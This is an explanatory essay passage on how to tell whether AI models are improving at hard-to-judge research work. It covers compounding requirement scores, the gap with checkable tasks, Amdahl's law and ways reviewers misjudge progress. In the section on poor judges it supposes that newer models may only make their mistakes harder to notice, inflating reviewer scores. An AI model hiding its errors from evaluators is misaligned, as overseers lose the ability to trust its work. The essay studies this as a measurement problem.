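Almost every attempt before GPT-5 failed as a whole, so someone who asked only whether the reproduction worked would have seen no progress for years and then a sudden jump. But the number of requirements met had been rising since GPT-3.5. Simple arithmetic shows how both can happen. If a model meets each requirement with probability $p$, independently of the others, its chance of meeting all of them is

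$$P(\text{all 14}) = p^{14}$$

When $p$ rises from 50% to 80%, a typical attempt meets about four more requirements, but the chance of meeting them all rises only from almost zero to 4%. When $p$ then rises to 95%, a typical attempt meets just two more, and the chance of meeting them all rises to 49%.

The experiment also suggests that whether a task is checkable depends partly on the model. In 2023, using the 14 requirements as a reward would have helped a developer little, because the attempts were all too far from correct to be scored differently. Once models produced partial solutions, the same list separated better attempts from worse ones.

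However, this was only one task, and people could check each requirement because they knew what a correct reproduction had to contain. Nobody can write a similar checklist for judging whether a new research project will be worthwhile. The experiment is a good reason not to conclude from repeated failure that progress has stalled, but it doesn't show that models' research judgement has been improving unnoticed.

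### Why a gap is not a stall

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan describe a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. Greenblatt thinks models are improving at both. In August he argued on the Dwarkesh Podcast that they were getting better at every part of AI research, including the taste and intuition needed to choose experiments. He thought they could already match mediocre machine-learning researchers, although he added that such researchers are not much help.

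Dwarkesh Patel objected that even in mathematics, AI had settled specific conjectures but had not produced a new theory on the scale of group theory, the study of symmetry. Greenblatt replied that models already find new constructions and new ways of thinking about a problem, and that these differ in degree, not in kind, from founding a field. He also thought that machine learning depends less on deep theory than mathematics does.

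Models can improve at hard-to-judge tasks even as their scores on those tasks fall further behind their scores on checkable ones. Suppose that models' scores rise from 40 to 90 on checkable tasks and from 20 to 35 on hard-to-judge tasks. The gap widens from 20 points to 55, yet the score on hard-to-judge tasks has risen by three-quarters. To find out whether progress on hard-to-judge tasks has stopped, researchers must therefore compare older and newer models on the same hard-to-judge tasks, rather than rely on the size of the gap.

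Even that comparison would not show whether RLHF has stalled, because models also improve for reasons other than human ratings, such as transfer from checkable tasks or training on citations. To isolate the effect of ratings, a developer could continue training two copies of a model in the same way, but use fresh human ratings for only one. Researchers would then have to compare the two copies' work using something more reliable than those ratings, such as the results of finished projects. None of the tests described here did this.

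A gap between progress on checkable work and progress on work that is hard to judge can matter a great deal even when neither has stalled. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2026) applies Amdahl's law, a rule from computing about how much faster a process gets when only part of it speeds up. If AI makes half the work in a research project a hundred times faster and the other half takes as long as before, the project goes only about twice as fast. Kapoor and Narayanan therefore expect quick progress on narrow goals such as making AI systems more efficient, but doubt that progress on checkable tasks alone will lead to an explosive acceleration of AI research as a whole.

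### How poor judges misread progress

Somebody has to judge hard-to-judge work to find out whether models are improving at it. If newer models only make their mistakes harder to notice, reviewers will score them higher and report progress that has not happened. Greenblatt often felt that a project was going well and later realised that it was not.

Reviewers can also underestimate progress. METR's staff considered none of the AI-designed tests useful. If next year's models design much better tests that still fall slightly short, the count of useful tests will still be zero. And if reviewers have trouble ranking strong proposals, as grant reviewers seem to, their ratings of a model's proposals could level off while the proposals keep improving.

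Specialists who follow the field closely can also misjudge models. Kirgis and colleagues surveyed twelve of their collaborators before any of them had seen results. Nine of the eleven who answered a question about engineering errors expected the agents to get stuck on them, but this hardly happened. The median respondent gave the agents a 30% chance of producing a paper good enough for at least a weak acceptance, and both papers fell well short of that standard.

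Benchmarks do not show whether models are improving at work that people find hard to judge, because most consist of well-defined, easily verified tasks, as the newsletter Understanding AI points out. They can also become too easy for newer models. Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks in METR's earlier collection, which made it hard to tell how much better it was than previous models.

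A fairer comparison would mix work from older and newer models, hide which model produced each piece, and ask the same experts to score it all in one session. They would need a scale with many steps to show improvement below the pass mark. Scoring everything together would prevent the experts' standards from shifting between one generation of models and the next, but it would not stop them from rewarding a more persuasive style.

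Questions with known results would help with that problem. The reviewers in Kirgis and colleagues' study had already investigated the same questions, so they could compare the agents' claims with their own findings. Kirgis and colleagues plan to repeat the exercise with more papers and newer models, including Opus 5 and Fable 5. If they keep the questions and reviewing standards comparable, the results could begin to show a trend.
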